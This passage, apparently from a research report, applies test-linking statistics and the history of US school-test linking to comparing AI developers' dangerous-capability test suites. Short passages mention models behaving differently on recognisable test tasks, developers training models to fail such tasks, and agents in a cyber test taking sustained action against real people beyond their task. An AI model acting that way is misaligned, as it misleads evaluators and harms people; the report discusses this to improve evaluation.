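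A very high score on one test usually reflects some luck and some skills that only that test rewards, so the best prediction for another test is closer to the average. This applies in both directions, so reversing the formula that predicts Y from X does not give the formula that predicts X from Y.

This matters at danger thresholds because predicted scores are less spread out than real ones. If scores follow a bell curve and a regulator sets its threshold 2 standard deviations above average on the second suite, about 2.3 per cent of models would exceed it by taking that suite, but only 0.7 per cent would have a predicted score above it. A regulator relying on predicted scores would therefore miss most of the models above the threshold. It should ask instead for the probability that each model exceeds the threshold, which is about 26 per cent for the model with a predicted score of 1.62.

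How much a prediction helps depends heavily on the correlation between the two tests. Moses (2014), in *Quantifying Error and Uncertainty Reductions in Scaling Functions*, compares the typical error of a prediction with the error of guessing the average. The share of error removed is 1 − √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation, so a prediction removes 41 per cent of the error when the correlation is 0.81. Removing half takes a correlation of about 0.87, which some researchers regard as the minimum for publishing a symmetric conversion table between two different tests. At a correlation of 0.5, using a symmetric linear conversion to estimate a missing score is no better than guessing the average, and below 0.5 it is worse.

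Projection requires the single-group design, since the correlation must come from test takers who took both tests. It could be useful when one test is very expensive. A developer might run a dozen models through both a question test and a full mock attack, then use the question test alone to estimate how later models would do in the attack. But the prediction holds only for models like those dozen. If a new training method improves answers to questions but does little for long attacks, the old formula will overestimate how well new models would do in the attack until somebody runs the mock attack again.

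### Moderation by numbers and by judgment

Moderation links tests that have different specifications and are taken by different groups. *Comparability Across Assessments* (Burton and Linn, 1994) describes how it worked in England, where teachers graded part of their own pupils' work.

In statistical moderation, the pupils also sat an external exam. Moderators either adjusted each school's marks to have the same average and spread as its exam results, or gave the teacher's top pupil the highest exam mark in the group, the second pupil the next highest, and so on. Both methods kept the teacher's ranking of the pupils and used the exam to set the level of the marks. For AI, a government institute could run a short exam on every company's models and use the results to rescale each company's own scores.

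This method assumes that the exam and the internal assessment measure largely the same skills. The English guidance that Burton and Linn review treats a correlation between the two below 0.5 or 0.6 as probably too low. It also warns against small groups, in which one odd result can distort everybody's marks, and a company's four models would be a very small group. The method could show that one company's scores are generally more generous than another's, but it would be a poor basis for deciding which of two similar models is more dangerous.

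Matching score distributions without a common exam is worse. Kolen imagines a test whose organisers rescale the scores to an average of 50 every February and every August, although the August candidates are stronger. The same candidate would therefore score higher in February. Rescaling the scores of each AI company's models to an average of 50 would likewise make the company with the most capable models look no better than its competitors, and would hide an improvement across all its models.

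Social moderation links tests through expert judgment rather than calculation. England's nine examination boards set different syllabuses and papers, so examiners from several boards would meet and grade samples of work from one another's boards. Burton and Linn describe a 1983 study by Johnson and Cohen in which examiners from three boards did this for physics, mathematics and French. In physics and mathematics, they could detect differences between the boards' standards with some consistency. In French, the results were too inconsistent for any definite conclusion, probably in part because the oral work was missing. Examiners from the same board also differed about as much as examiners from different boards.

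Two AI companies could use the same procedure to check whether their thresholds mean the same thing. Experts from both would read both companies' records of tests in which models came close to a threshold, and judge whether each model needed stronger safeguards. Missing evidence, such as details a company had removed for security, could undermine the exercise, as the missing oral work did in French. Agreement would support a threshold claim. The judgments would not measure the gap between two models, but they would address what an attacker could really do with them, which a statistical link leaves out.

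However, the experts' employers might both prefer a lenient threshold. The English literature on moderation suggests some protection, such as having moderators or a random draw, rather than the teachers, choose the work for review, and including outside specialists. Burton and Linn conclude that neither kind of moderation is satisfactory alone, and suggest using an external exam to find suspicious results and expert review to resolve them. That seems sensible for AI as well. A short government exam could show which company's ratings look out of line, and reviewers could spend their time on those.

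### Different names for the same links

Authors use these terms differently, and "calibration" causes the most confusion. The National Research Council committee's final report reserves it for tests that share a framework. Its interim report, *Coming to Terms*, also applies it to tests with different purposes or content frameworks, which is a much weaker claim. *Linking and Equating Terminology* notes that users of the Rasch model, the θ − b formula above, use "calibration" to mean estimating the difficulty of a test's items. Moses no longer uses it to name a kind of link, because it sometimes means putting tests for successive grades on one scale and sometimes means fitting item response models. He uses "concordance" for a symmetric conversion between similar but distinct tests, such as the SAT and the ACT. In machine learning, a calibrated model is one whose stated confidence matches how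 often it is right.

The order of the links isn't fixed either. Linn says "prediction" where others say "projection", and lists it after statistical moderation. Moses calls prediction and projection the least restrictive kind of link because they require little of the tests themselves, although some test takers must have taken both. If a company reports that it has "calibrated" its suite against a competitor's, readers therefore need to know which models took both suites, or which tasks the suites shared, to judge the comparison.

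## What happened when the United States tried to link its school tests?

In the late 1990s, American schools had much the same problem AI developers have now. The 50 states and about 15,000 school districts chose their own tests, so nobody could tell from the scores alone whether pupils in one state were doing better than those in another. In 1997, President Clinton proposed Voluntary National Tests in reading for fourth-graders (aged about nine) and mathematics for eighth-graders (about thirteen). Opponents suggested that statistical links among the existing tests might make scores comparable without a new test. That November, Congress asked the National Research Council whether such links were feasible.

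If the tests could be linked, states could keep their own tests and curricula and still give parents a score with a national meaning. Otherwise, the obvious alternative would be a common test, though the Council took no position on whether the country should have one. Its final report, *Uncommon Measures* (1999), was mostly negative about links and reviewed a series of instructive failures.

### A national survey that gives no pupil a score

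Most of these were attempts to link a state's test to the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal survey that tests samples of pupils in key subjects and reports results for the nation, the states and large groups of pupils. Each pupil answers only two or three short blocks of questions, and different pupils answer different blocks. This lets the survey cover far more material than one pupil could sit through, but no pupil answers enough questions to get a valid individual score.

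NAEP also sorts performance into levels called basic, proficient and advanced. Its scores within a grade have a standard deviation of about 30 to 35 points, which helps in judging the size of the errors below.

### What the Council told Congress

The National Research Council reached two of its four conclusions in an interim report in June 1998. It rejected a single scale for all existing state and commercial tests because tests of the same subject covered different material. The Council pointed out that one state's eighth-grade mathematics test might focus largely on multiplication and division, while another stressed pattern recognition and other preparation for algebra. Even percentiles weren't comparable, because publishers ranked pupils against different national samples, so two pupils at the 85th percentile on different tests might not be equally good.

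It also rejected converting individual pupils' scores on all these tests into NAEP scores or levels. NAEP reflects a national consensus about what schools should teach rather than any one state's curriculum, and only about half its questions are multiple-choice. Question format can greatly affect results. In the most extreme case the National Research Council cites, from a 1990 trial, 78 per cent of pupils would have reached "basic" or higher based on the multiple-choice questions, but only 3 per cent based on the questions that required extended answers.

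The final report concluded that linking fewer tests wouldn't help unless the tests were very similar. Statisticians might be able to link two tests under limited conditions, but what anyone could infer from the link would depend on the tests' content, format, margins of error, uses and consequences. Small changes in procedure could matter too. After NAEP changed the procedures it had used to measure reading in 1984, the 1986 results showed large losses among 9- and 17-year-olds. Researchers traced the losses to several very small effects, none of which could have caused them alone.

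The fourth conclusion was that links between NAEP and most existing tests would be unstable and potentially misleading for individual pupils. The Council thought a link might be possible if a sample of pupils took both the other test and a longer version of NAEP, with perhaps six blocks of questions, provided that the two tests were similar enough. A second Council report, *Embedding Questions*, examined putting common questions inside state tests.

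### Eight reading tests, out of date on arrival

The most ambitious attempt was already 25 years old. In the early 1970s Congress wanted to know whether Title I, a federal education programme, was improving pupils' reading, but schools used different reading tests. The resulting Anchor Test Study linked eight tests that made up almost 90 per cent of the reading tests then used in the states. About 200,000 pupils took part in the phase that set national norms. To link the tests, researchers gave two tests to each pupil in 21 samples of about 5,000. The contract cost a million dollars.

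The linking worked technically. The National Research Council reports that the study produced comparable scores for vocabulary and comprehension, and that the relationships between the tests were similar for boys and girls, though not for different racial groups. But the results were obsolete by the time they came out, mainly because the tests had changed. Each new test required repeating the procedure, and the old links needed regular checks because schools might start teaching towards one test and not the others.

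California later considered a similar scheme, in which districts would choose from a list of linked commercial tests. Experts objected that the tests now differed more than the reading tests of the 1970s had. Schools could also earn money for high scores, so districts might pick whichever test best fitted their curriculum. The state dropped the plan and chose a single test.

### One score, four translations

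A cheaper approach is to match percentiles between a state's results on its own test and its NAEP results, so that no pupil has to take both. Ercikan (1997) tried this in four states that used slightly different versions of the California Achievement Test, which the publisher had already put on a common scale. A score of 56 on that scale converted to a NAEP score of 254, 260, 268 or 274, depending on the state. Sound links would have given about the same NAEP score in every state.

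The gaps between the lowest figure and the others range from about 0.18 to 0.6 standard deviations. If one state's link put a pupil at the 50th percentile nationally, the others would have put the same pupil between the 57th and 72nd. Ercikan couldn't determine whether the cause was the test versions, their content, the pupils' motivation or the pupils themselves. Two AI companies that each linked their own results to a government exam could likewise end up with conversion tables that disagree and no way to explain why.

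Linn and Kiplinger (1995) checked whether such links last. They built conversion tables from four states' 1990 results and applied them to the 1992 results. The differences between the two years ranged from zero to 0.15 standard deviations. The tables could estimate a state's average but were inaccurate near the top and bottom of the scale. Errors at the top would be a serious weakness in a hazard test. Linn and Kiplinger also made separate links for boys and girls in two states. These links agreed for high scores but differed by about 10 NAEP points for low ones.

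North Carolina used a better design, in which 2,824 pupils from 99 schools answered questions from both tests, some starting with the NAEP questions and others with the state's. The link predicted statewide figures, such as the average, with only modest error. But the two tests still didn't measure the same thing, and separate links for two ethnic groups differed by about 0.28 standard deviations. Some of that difference may have been an artefact of the regression. Even allowing for that, the Council estimated that using one link for everybody would misstate a group's results by at least 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations on average.

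### From a state's average to a single pupil

McLaughlin (1998) tested how well a link could predict an individual pupil's result. He matched pupils' NAEP results with their scores on state mathematics tests in four states, using eight samples of 1,852 to 2,444 pupils. The predictions had two sources of error. NAEP's measurement error had a standard deviation of 9 or 10 points in most of the states, because each pupil answered so few questions. The error in predicting NAEP results from state test scores had a standard deviation of 16 to 20 points.

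Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. With 9.5 and 18 points, from the middle of those ranges, the total is:

√(9.5² + 18²) ≈ 20 points

A 95 per cent interval extends about two of these standard deviations either way, so it is about 80 points wide. The National Research Council gives the width as more than 70 points, or roughly two standard deviations of NAEP scores. With an interval that wide, a pupil whose linked score is exactly the national average could be anywhere from about the 16th percentile to the 84th. Waltman (1997) likewise found that two linked tests often put the same pupil at different achievement levels.

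A link can get a state's average nearly right and still be useless for individual pupils, because part of the error differs from pupil to pupil and largely cancels out in an average. If each pupil's error has a standard deviation of 18 points and the errors are independent, the error in the average for 400 pupils has a standard deviation of only 18/√400, or 0.9 points.

Errors that pupils share don't cancel out when scores are averaged. Suppose researchers develop a link in a state whose curriculum favours test A, then apply it in a state whose curriculum doesn't. Pupils in the second state will do worse on test A than their scores on test B would suggest, so the link will underestimate how all of them would do on test B. The National Research Council points out that a larger sample doesn't reduce this kind of bias.

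### Why high stakes make a link decay

NAEP has few consequences for pupils or teachers, but state tests often have serious ones, such as rewards or sanctions for schools. Once those begin, teachers have good reason to spend more time on what the state test covers, and pupils get better at it. Their NAEP scores rise less, because nobody is preparing them for the material that only NAEP covers. A conversion table made before the consequences began will then overestimate pupils' NAEP scores as their state scores rise. The Council found signs of this in Kentucky and North Carolina, where scores had improved somewhat more on the state tests than on NAEP.

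Newer evidence suggests that state scores do rise faster than NAEP scores, but by a smaller margin than they used to. Reardon, Ho and Min (2026), in *Two Watches*, compared two-year changes on state tests and on NAEP between 2009 and 2024, leaving out the pandemic years. On average, state scores rose about 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores every two years. Two earlier studies had put the figure at 0.08. If the gap kept growing by 0.05 every two years, a six-year-old conversion table would overstate NAEP results by about 5 points.

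The gains on state tests may partly reflect real learning of what each state wanted its pupils to learn. Pupils may also have learned tricks that work only on that test, and some schools cheated. The old table is wrong whatever the cause. *Two Watches* estimates that the true changes on the two kinds of test have a correlation of between 0.74 and 0.83, so correcting for the average drift wouldn't make the trends agree in every state. Links can also fail completely when a state replaces its test or moves its pass marks. Between 2013 and 2015, when many states adopted new tests, only 17 per cent of the state results that could have been compared across the two years remained on a comparable scale.

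Stakes affect how hard people try on a test as well as how they are taught. In 1992 researchers gave 8,239 applicants to the US military a NAEP survey alongside the armed forces' entrance test, and told them that the survey had no stakes. The statistical link between the two tests was excellent, with discrepancies of about 0.02 standard deviations. But it placed the applicants much lower on the NAEP scale than the entrance test's own norms implied, and the researchers suspected that many of them hadn't tried very hard on the survey. A link can fit its data almost perfectly and still be wrong if people took only one of the tests seriously. *Educational Measurement* (2026), a standard reference work, reports that earlier research showed that validity evidence gathered under low stakes isn't sufficient under high stakes.

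### Linking districts instead of pupils

The best case for linking comes from people who gave up on individual scores. Reardon, Kalogrides and Ho (2021), in *Validation Methods for Aggregate-Level Test Scale Linking*, put the average scores of American school districts on the NAEP scale, although most districts have no NAEP results of their own. Their method uses each state's NAEP results to place the state, and the state's own test to place districts within it:

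district's NAEP average = state's NAEP average + (d/√reliability) × state's NAEP standard deviation

Here d is the district's distance from the state average on the state test, in standard deviations. Measurement error makes districts look closer together than they are, and dividing by the square root of the test's reliability corrects for this. Suppose a state has a NAEP average of 240 and a standard deviation of 35, and its own test has a reliability of 0.9. A district 0.3 standard deviations above the state average then gets 240 + (0.3/0.95) × 35, or about 251.

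The method makes the strong assumption that districts would differ from each other on NAEP as they do on the state test. NAEP reports averages for some large cities, which allows a check. In a 2018 working paper, Reardon and colleagues compared their estimates with the real NAEP averages of up to 20 of these districts, none of which they had used to make the link. The correlation was 0.95 and the typical error was about 4 points, or 0.12 standard deviations. On average the estimates were 1.8 points too high. The typical error was about the same for boys, girls, and white, black and Hispanic pupils. The estimates also correlated at 0.93 with results on another test that several thousand districts had chosen to give.

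Some of the largest errors were for Atlanta in 2009, where the link estimated much higher scores than pupils got on NAEP. Investigators later found systematic cheating on that year's state test. In 2011 and 2013, after the cheating had come to light, Atlanta's errors were no larger than other cities'.

These results are much better than McLaughlin's, but they don't refute the Council. Reardon and colleagues meant their estimates for research into broad patterns, not for judging schools, and they warn against ranking districts in different states whose averages are close. Two published replies to the 2021 paper were also cautious. Bolt (2021) saw preliminary support for using the links in research but wanted further work on possible sources of bias in districts' results. Davison (2021) suspected the errors might depend on how well a district performed, and thought the data might support the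 method only over a limited range.

If pupils' errors were independent, they would almost cancel out in a large city's average. The 4 points of error that remain after correcting for sampling error must therefore come largely from something a district's pupils share, such as what their schools teach or how seriously they take the state test.

### A model is more like a pupil than a district

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know about that particular model, much like someone judging a single pupil, so McLaughlin's results are the more relevant warning. Nobody knows whether two companies' hacking suites would predict each other better or worse than two mathematics tests do, so his numbers are not a forecast for AI, but the errors should combine in the same way.

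Averaging a thousand runs of one model doesn't help as much as averaging a district's students, because every run has the same strengths and gaps. It removes luck but leaves most of the prediction error. In McLaughlin's case, eliminating NAEP's measurement error entirely would have narrowed the 95 per cent interval only from about 80 points to 71. More runs would also remove some noise from the results on the suite used to make the prediction, but not the differences in what the two suites test.

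Models, however, are much easier to test than pupils. In North Carolina, fatigue and the order of the questions affected the results, which needn't happen with models. If companies A and B gave an institute full access to their models and test suites, it could run A's model on B's suite instead of predicting the result. Linking matters for AI mostly where companies refuse that access.

With so few models, it is hard to check whether a link treats all companies alike. Suppose an institute has five models from each of two companies, and its predictions have errors of 18 points, as McLaughlin's did. The average error would have to differ between the companies by about 22 points before the difference stood out from chance. To detect a gap of about 9 points, like the one between ethnic groups in North Carolina, the institute would need about 30 models from each company.

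Researchers could still use group links to answer some questions about AI, such as whether this year's models are better at hacking on average than last year's, because errors peculiar to each model would partly cancel out. But a regulator couldn't use the average to decide whether one company's new model needs stronger safeguards.

The most important lesson for AI is probably that links decay, although scores may drift in the opposite direction because AI companies may prefer low scores, whereas schools want high ones. Once the results had consequences, a company might put less effort into elicitation on its own suite, or train the model out of exactly the behaviours its propensity tests measure. Either way, the company's suite would come to show less danger than an independent exam does, and a link made before the results had consequences would understate the risk. An institute would have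 to keep renewing the link, and should treat a growing gap between the suite and the exam as a reason to investigate, just as Atlanta's results would have been.

That only works if the independent exam stays independent. When states proposed linking their tests to NAEP, some people worried that this would make NAEP less useful as an outside check, since part of its value came from its low stakes for students and schools. A government hazard exam would have the same problem if its results alone decided which models needed stronger safeguards, because companies would then have as much reason to prepare for it as for their own tests.

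## Can secret tasks shared by all developers link their test suites?

A trusted body, such as a national AI institute, could write secret tasks and add the same ones to every developer's test suite instead of running a separate government exam. Companies A and B would then have these anchor tasks in common, while each kept the rest of its suite private.

### Separating the models from the suites

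The body first decides what the anchors should measure, such as the ability to break into a company's network, and writes tasks at several levels of difficulty. It can test them on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so no developer has to see the tasks at this stage. Company A then runs its model on its own 100 tasks and on 20 anchors, and company B does the same with its own model and suite. For the anchors, both companies follow the body's instructions on tools, attempts and grading.

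In the running example, A's model solved 60 of A's tasks and B's model solved 45 of B's. Suppose A's model also solves 12 of the 20 anchors and B's model solves 14. In logits, the results are:

| | Own suite | Anchors | How much harder the suite is than the anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's model | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0 |
| B's model | −0.20 | 0.85 | 1.05 |

Both models were tested on the same anchors, so the gap of 0.44 logits there estimates how far B's model is ahead. The last column compares each model with itself, which leaves only the difficulty of the tasks. B's suite seems to be 1.05 logits harder than A's, and adjusting for that turns A's apparent lead of 0.61 into a deficit of 0.44.

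That comparison uses only the anchors, so the 200 private tasks add nothing to it. But once the companies know how much harder B's suite is, they can compare next year's models using only their private results, provided neither suite changes. Companies can also link suites by testing the same models on both, as *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) does with subsets of a benchmark, but this method has its own problems.

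### Mean-sigma and Stocking–Lord

The subtraction above assumes that a logit is the same size in both companies' results. More flexible statistical models allow some tasks to separate strong AI models from weak ones more sharply than others. Each company's analysis then has its own zero and its own unit, often chosen so that the AI models it tested have an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Every anchor has one difficulty on A's scale and another on B's, and the analyst needs a formula to convert one into the other.

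The mean-sigma method chooses the formula that gives the anchors the same average and the same spread on both scales:

position on A's scale = k × (position on B's scale) + m

k = (standard deviation of anchor difficulties on A's scale) / (standard deviation on B's scale)

m = (average anchor difficulty on A's scale) − k × (average on B's scale)

Suppose three anchors have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 on A's scale and −1.6, −0.8 and 0 on B's. The spread on A's scale is 1.25 times as large, so k is 1.25, and m is 0 − 1.25 × (−0.8), or 1. A model with an ability of 1 on B's scale therefore has an ability of 1.25 × 1 + 1, or 2.25, on A's.

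*Developing a Common Metric in Item Response Theory* (1982) introduced the Stocking–Lord method, which uses more of the information in the results. The analyst works out how many anchors a model at each level of ability should solve, first from A's results and then from B's, and picks the k and m that bring the two curves closest together. *IRT Equating using mirt*, a statistics tutorial, describes two alternatives. The analyst can fix the anchors at the difficulties found in A's results before analysing B's, or analyse both sets of results together and treat the tasks a company didn't run as missing data.

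All of these need a decent estimate of each anchor's difficulty, which takes results from many models. If B has tested only four, its estimates will be noisy, and noise makes the anchors' difficulties look more spread out than they are. Suppose the true standard deviation of the difficulties is 1 on both scales, but the estimation errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for A and 1 for B. Mean-sigma would then give a k of about 0.79 (√1.25/√2) instead of the correct 1. With so few models, it is probably safer to leave k at 1 and estimate only the shift.

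### Twenty anchors are not enough

If every outcome is independent, the standard error of the gap between two models on n anchors is:

√(1/(n × p₁(1 − p₁)) + 1/(n × p₂(1 − p₂)))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of anchors that the two models solve. With 20 anchors and shares of 0.6 and 0.7, the standard error is about 0.67 logits, larger than the 0.44 gap between the models. The 95 per cent interval runs from a 1.75-logit lead for B's model to a 0.87-logit lead for A's, so the companies still wouldn't know which model is better at hacking.

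Reducing the standard error to 0.2 would take about 220 anchors. That would be enough to rank two models about 0.4 logits apart, but not to measure the gap very precisely.

Even 220 anchors are too few unless their difficulty is close to the models' level. If both models solve about 95 per cent of them, the same precision requires more than 1,000. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes the same weakness in anchor sets for language models, and proposes generating new tasks near a model's level when the existing anchors are too easy or too hard.

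Pairing the results by task makes the comparison considerably more precise, because some anchors are easier than others for both models and much of that shared variation cancels out. Suppose both models solve the same 11 anchors, A's model alone solves one more, and B's alone solves three more. Pairing then reduces the standard error from 0.67 to about 0.43, and with the same degree of overlap, about 95 anchors would reduce it to 0.2. But the companies would have to report which anchors their models solved, not just how many. The evidence from 20 anchors would also still be weak, because the models differ on only four tasks, and four tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 3 to 1 about 63 per cent of the time.

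Repeated attempts reduce the effect of luck on the results but can't make up for having few tasks. If the true gap between the models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of one logit, 20 anchor tasks leave a standard error of at least 0.22 (1/√20), however many times the models attempt them. With eleven attempts at each anchor, or 220 outcomes in all, the total standard error would be about 0.30.

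*FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark of materials research problems, already uses both techniques. It averages 16 attempts per problem for two of the seven models, makes paired comparisons between models, and treats differences that aren't statistically significant as unresolved.

Companies could also run more of their models on the anchors. Using five similar models each instead of one would reduce the standard error of the estimated difference in difficulty between the two suites from about 0.73 to about 0.33, if the models' errors were independent. But one company's models often share training data and methods, so they may all do unusually well on the same anchor, and adding more of them wouldn't remove that error.

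### What the anchors have to be like

The arithmetic works only if the anchors represent everything the two suites are meant to measure. Suppose A's model is one logit better than B's at finding flaws in code and one logit worse at moving unnoticed through a network. If all the anchors involve finding flaws, A's model will appear to be one logit better at hacking in general. More anchors of the same kind would make this estimate more precise without correcting it. The suites differ largely because the companies have different threat models, so the anchors can link only the part the suites have in common, which may be small.

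The anchors' difficulty relative to other tasks also has to be the same for both companies' models, and it may not be when the models come from different families. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) addresses a similar problem in translated AI benchmarks by using as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varies least between languages.

Both companies must run the anchors under the same conditions and put as much effort into elicitation on the anchors as on their own tasks. Suppose B tunes its software for its own suite but runs the anchors carelessly, so its model scores half a logit too low on them. B's suite will then look half a logit easier than it is. When B later tests a new model on that suite alone, the link will understate the model's ability by half a logit.

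### Why the Council rejected embedded questions

Congress considered a very similar scheme for American schools. After the National Research Council rejected statistical links among existing tests, Congress asked whether states could include questions from NAEP or another national test in their own tests to give each pupil a national score. The Council's *Embedding Questions* (1999) reached three conclusions.

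The first was that embedding part of a national test would not produce valid, reliable and comparable scores for individual pupils while the state and national programmes differed substantially. The surrounding questions can change how pupils respond to an embedded one. A small selection of questions gives an unreliable score and may not represent the national test. States also test at different times of year, with different rules and stakes. The Council thought that states could resolve the differences in timing, but that differences in use, motivation and security might be impossible to overcome.

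The second conclusion was that the whole national test could instead provide a common measure if every state gave it under the same standard conditions. States could give their own questions separately at about the same time, and could also count some answers from the national test towards the state score.

The third was that embedding looks more efficient than giving two tests, but is often complex and burdensome and may compromise security. Achieve, Inc., an independent policy organisation, had already abandoned its own attempt after looking at the difficulties.

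AI testing avoids some of these problems. Neighbouring tasks can't affect a model that starts afresh on each one, and the model can attempt hundreds of anchors several times each, whereas a pupil might have time for only a few dozen questions. The main limit on sample size is then money, and testing could be very expensive if each anchor is a mock attack lasting many hours.

Motivation remains a problem because each developer decides how hard to work at elicitation. A model may also notice that the anchor tasks look different from the company's other tasks and behave differently on them, which matters most in propensity tests. Security is worse than in school testing because the company that runs the anchors on its current model will also train the next one.

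The Council's alternative therefore suits AI better than embedding. States liked embedding mainly because it saved pupils' time, but a model's time hardly needs saving. An institute could run a whole exam on every company's model with the same tools and the same elicitation effort, and so compare the models directly. The companies could still use their own suites to look for dangers the exam leaves out. The Council warned that coaching could inflate scores even on a whole test, so this design also depends on keeping the tasks secret.

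Embedded tasks might still help compare developers' danger thresholds. The Council tentatively suggested that embedded questions could show whether a state's standards were as demanding as national ones. An institute could similarly use embedded tasks to check whether A's danger threshold is more demanding than B's. As the Council noted about schools, though, two standards can be equally demanding even when the tests measure different things.

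### A national testbed with blind data

NIST has started to build a shared test of this kind, though not for dangerous capabilities. In July 2026 it announced the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), in which developers volunteer their models for testing on unseen data (NIST, 2026). Other organisations supply the datasets and tasks. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), the agency acts as a neutral host and will publish named models' scores with measures of uncertainty. The programme began with three tests and results from one model, and NIST hopes to expand it to hundreds of tasks, datasets and subject areas.

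NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the three tests, all of which involve interpreting images. One has 641 trials on quantum dots, tiny structures that can hold single electrons. Another has 10,000 trials on variants in the human genome, and the third has 3,000 on recognising public safety events. If each genome trial is either a success or a failure, the difference between two models that each get about half of them right would have a standard error of about 0.03 logits. No developer is likely to run 10,000 mock attacks, so comparisons based on mock attacks would probably be less precise.

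AITE is closer to the Council's alternative than to embedding, because every model takes the same whole test and none of its tasks go into the developers' own suites. It could link those suites only if developers also ran the same models on them. Even then, the link would be useful only for suites that measured something similar. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting a model to do as well on new data and tasks as it does on the current ones.

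The custody arrangements are more relevant to hazard tests. NIST protects the data and models it receives as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive material that isn't secret enough to classify. That protection might be enough for many cyber tasks, but not for anchors that contain classified information about weapons.

### Who gets to see the anchors

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that when outside evaluators test a model through its developer's ordinary interface, the developer receives their prompts in readable form. The developer can promise not to store the prompts or train on them, but a prompt may still end up in training data by accident. Evaluators could avoid this by running the model on their own machines, but Trask and colleagues know of no developer that has handed over a readable copy of a frontier model's weights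 (the numbers that make up the trained model) just to protect a benchmark.

Companies that host models can also leak what users send them. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes how the security researcher HD Moore put fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. The results revealed a breach or misuse, and a service that routes requests among providers disconnected three providers. An institute could plant decoy tasks among its anchors to detect leaks in the same way.

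Leaking a few anchors could badly distort the link. If A's model solves 15 of the 20 instead of 12 because three solutions were in its training data, its ability and the difficulty of A's suite would both appear 0.69 logits higher than they are. The link would then overstate the ability of A's later models. A developer that wanted its models to look safe could instead train them to fail on tasks like the anchors.

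An evaluator and a developer can keep both the tasks and the model private by using a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the operator can't read it. The chips also sign a fingerprint of the running software. Both parties check the fingerprint, the evaluator sends in the encrypted tasks and the developer sends in the encrypted weights, and both approve the code. The enclave releases only the agreed results.

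In August 2026, Google DeepMind and several partners reported the first double-blind test of a proprietary model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see the evaluators' prompts. Some of those prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed, and they covered chemical, biological and nuclear hazards as well as cyberattacks. The pilot is therefore a good precedent for anchor tasks.

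The evaluators in the pilot still had to trust Google because, as Trask and colleagues acknowledge, they couldn't inspect all of the model's code, and Google's own services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a model small enough to fit on a single processor, whereas the largest models would need many enclaves working together. It also used only prompts, but hacking tests need a mock network to attack. The biggest practical obstacles were legal agreements and code review, which might take less effort if an institute repeated the same procedure with every developer.

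### Replacing old anchors

Secret tasks can also become less useful for comparing models over time. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 benchmarks and found that 29 no longer separated the best models well. Benchmarks with private test data did no better than public ones. Only four of the 60 were private, so this is weak evidence about secrecy, but it fits the general pattern that older benchmarks separate models less well. The researchers recommend rotating hidden subsets of tasks and deciding in advance when to revise or retire a benchmark.

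An institute could replace part of its anchor set each year and run the old and new anchors on the same models to keep scores on the same scale. This would also help reveal leaks. If one company's new model did much better on old anchors than on new ones of similar difficulty, the institute should suspect that the old ones had reached the model's training data. But each replacement adds error. If every yearly link has an independent standard error of 0.2 logits, a comparison across five links has a standard error of about 0.45 logits. Keeping a few old anchors for many years would reduce this accumulated error, but those anchors would have the most time to leak.

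### The danger in the tasks themselves

Some anchors would be dangerous to share even if nobody trained on them, because each company that receives a realistic task about enhancing a virus is another place it could be stolen from. An institute could use harmless substitutes, such as tasks with a related but safe organism, but these might not represent the dangerous skill as well.

Running the tasks also carries risks. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AI agents in one of its cyber tests took sustained action against real people, beyond what their task called for. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened controls on internet access before resuming most of its work. Such precautions are sensible, but they can affect the link between test suites. An agent may find the same anchor harder with restricted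 internet access in October than with open access in July, so an institute that changed its rules would have to re-estimate the difficulty of its anchors.

An intelligence agency might be the most secure custodian of the secret tasks. A US executive order, EO 14409, sets up classified benchmarks for AI models' cyber capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities, act as independent assessors. Such a centre could check whether anchor tasks represent the intended skill and whether they favour any company's models, without making the tasks public.

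## How does item response theory place different tasks on one scale?

Anchor tasks are deliberately included in two suites to link them. Item response theory (IRT) can use any overlap in a collection of results, planned or not. It can even compare two models that have never attempted the same task, provided that other models' results link the tasks each one attempted. The US government already uses IRT to estimate how far Chinese AI models lag behind American ones.

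### From log-odds to a curve

In the formula introduced earlier, the log-odds of success equal a model's ability θ minus a task's difficulty b. Solving for the probability gives:

P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

An AI model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. If its ability is one logit higher, it succeeds 73 per cent of the time, and if one logit lower, 27 per cent. The probability of success forms an S-shaped curve when plotted against ability, and a harder task has the same curve further to the right. Statisticians call this the one-parameter logistic model, or 1PL, because it describes each task by a single number, its difficulty.

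The two-parameter model, or 2PL, gives each task a second number, its discrimination a:

P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Discrimination (*a*) is the steepness of the curve, or how sharply the task separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model one logit above a task's difficulty succeeds 88 per cent of the time if *a* is 2, but 62 per cent if *a* is 0.5.

The choice between the 1PL and the 2PL can change which model looks more capable. Under the 1PL, models that attempt the same tasks and solve the same number of them get the same ability estimate. *Position: AI Evaluations Should Be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) warns that under the 2PL they may not. Suppose twenty tasks all have a difficulty of 0, but ten have a discrimination of 2 and ten have a discrimination of 0.5. One model solves only the first ten and another only the last ten. The 1PL puts both models at 0,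 while the 2PL puts the first at 0.86 and the second at −0.86.

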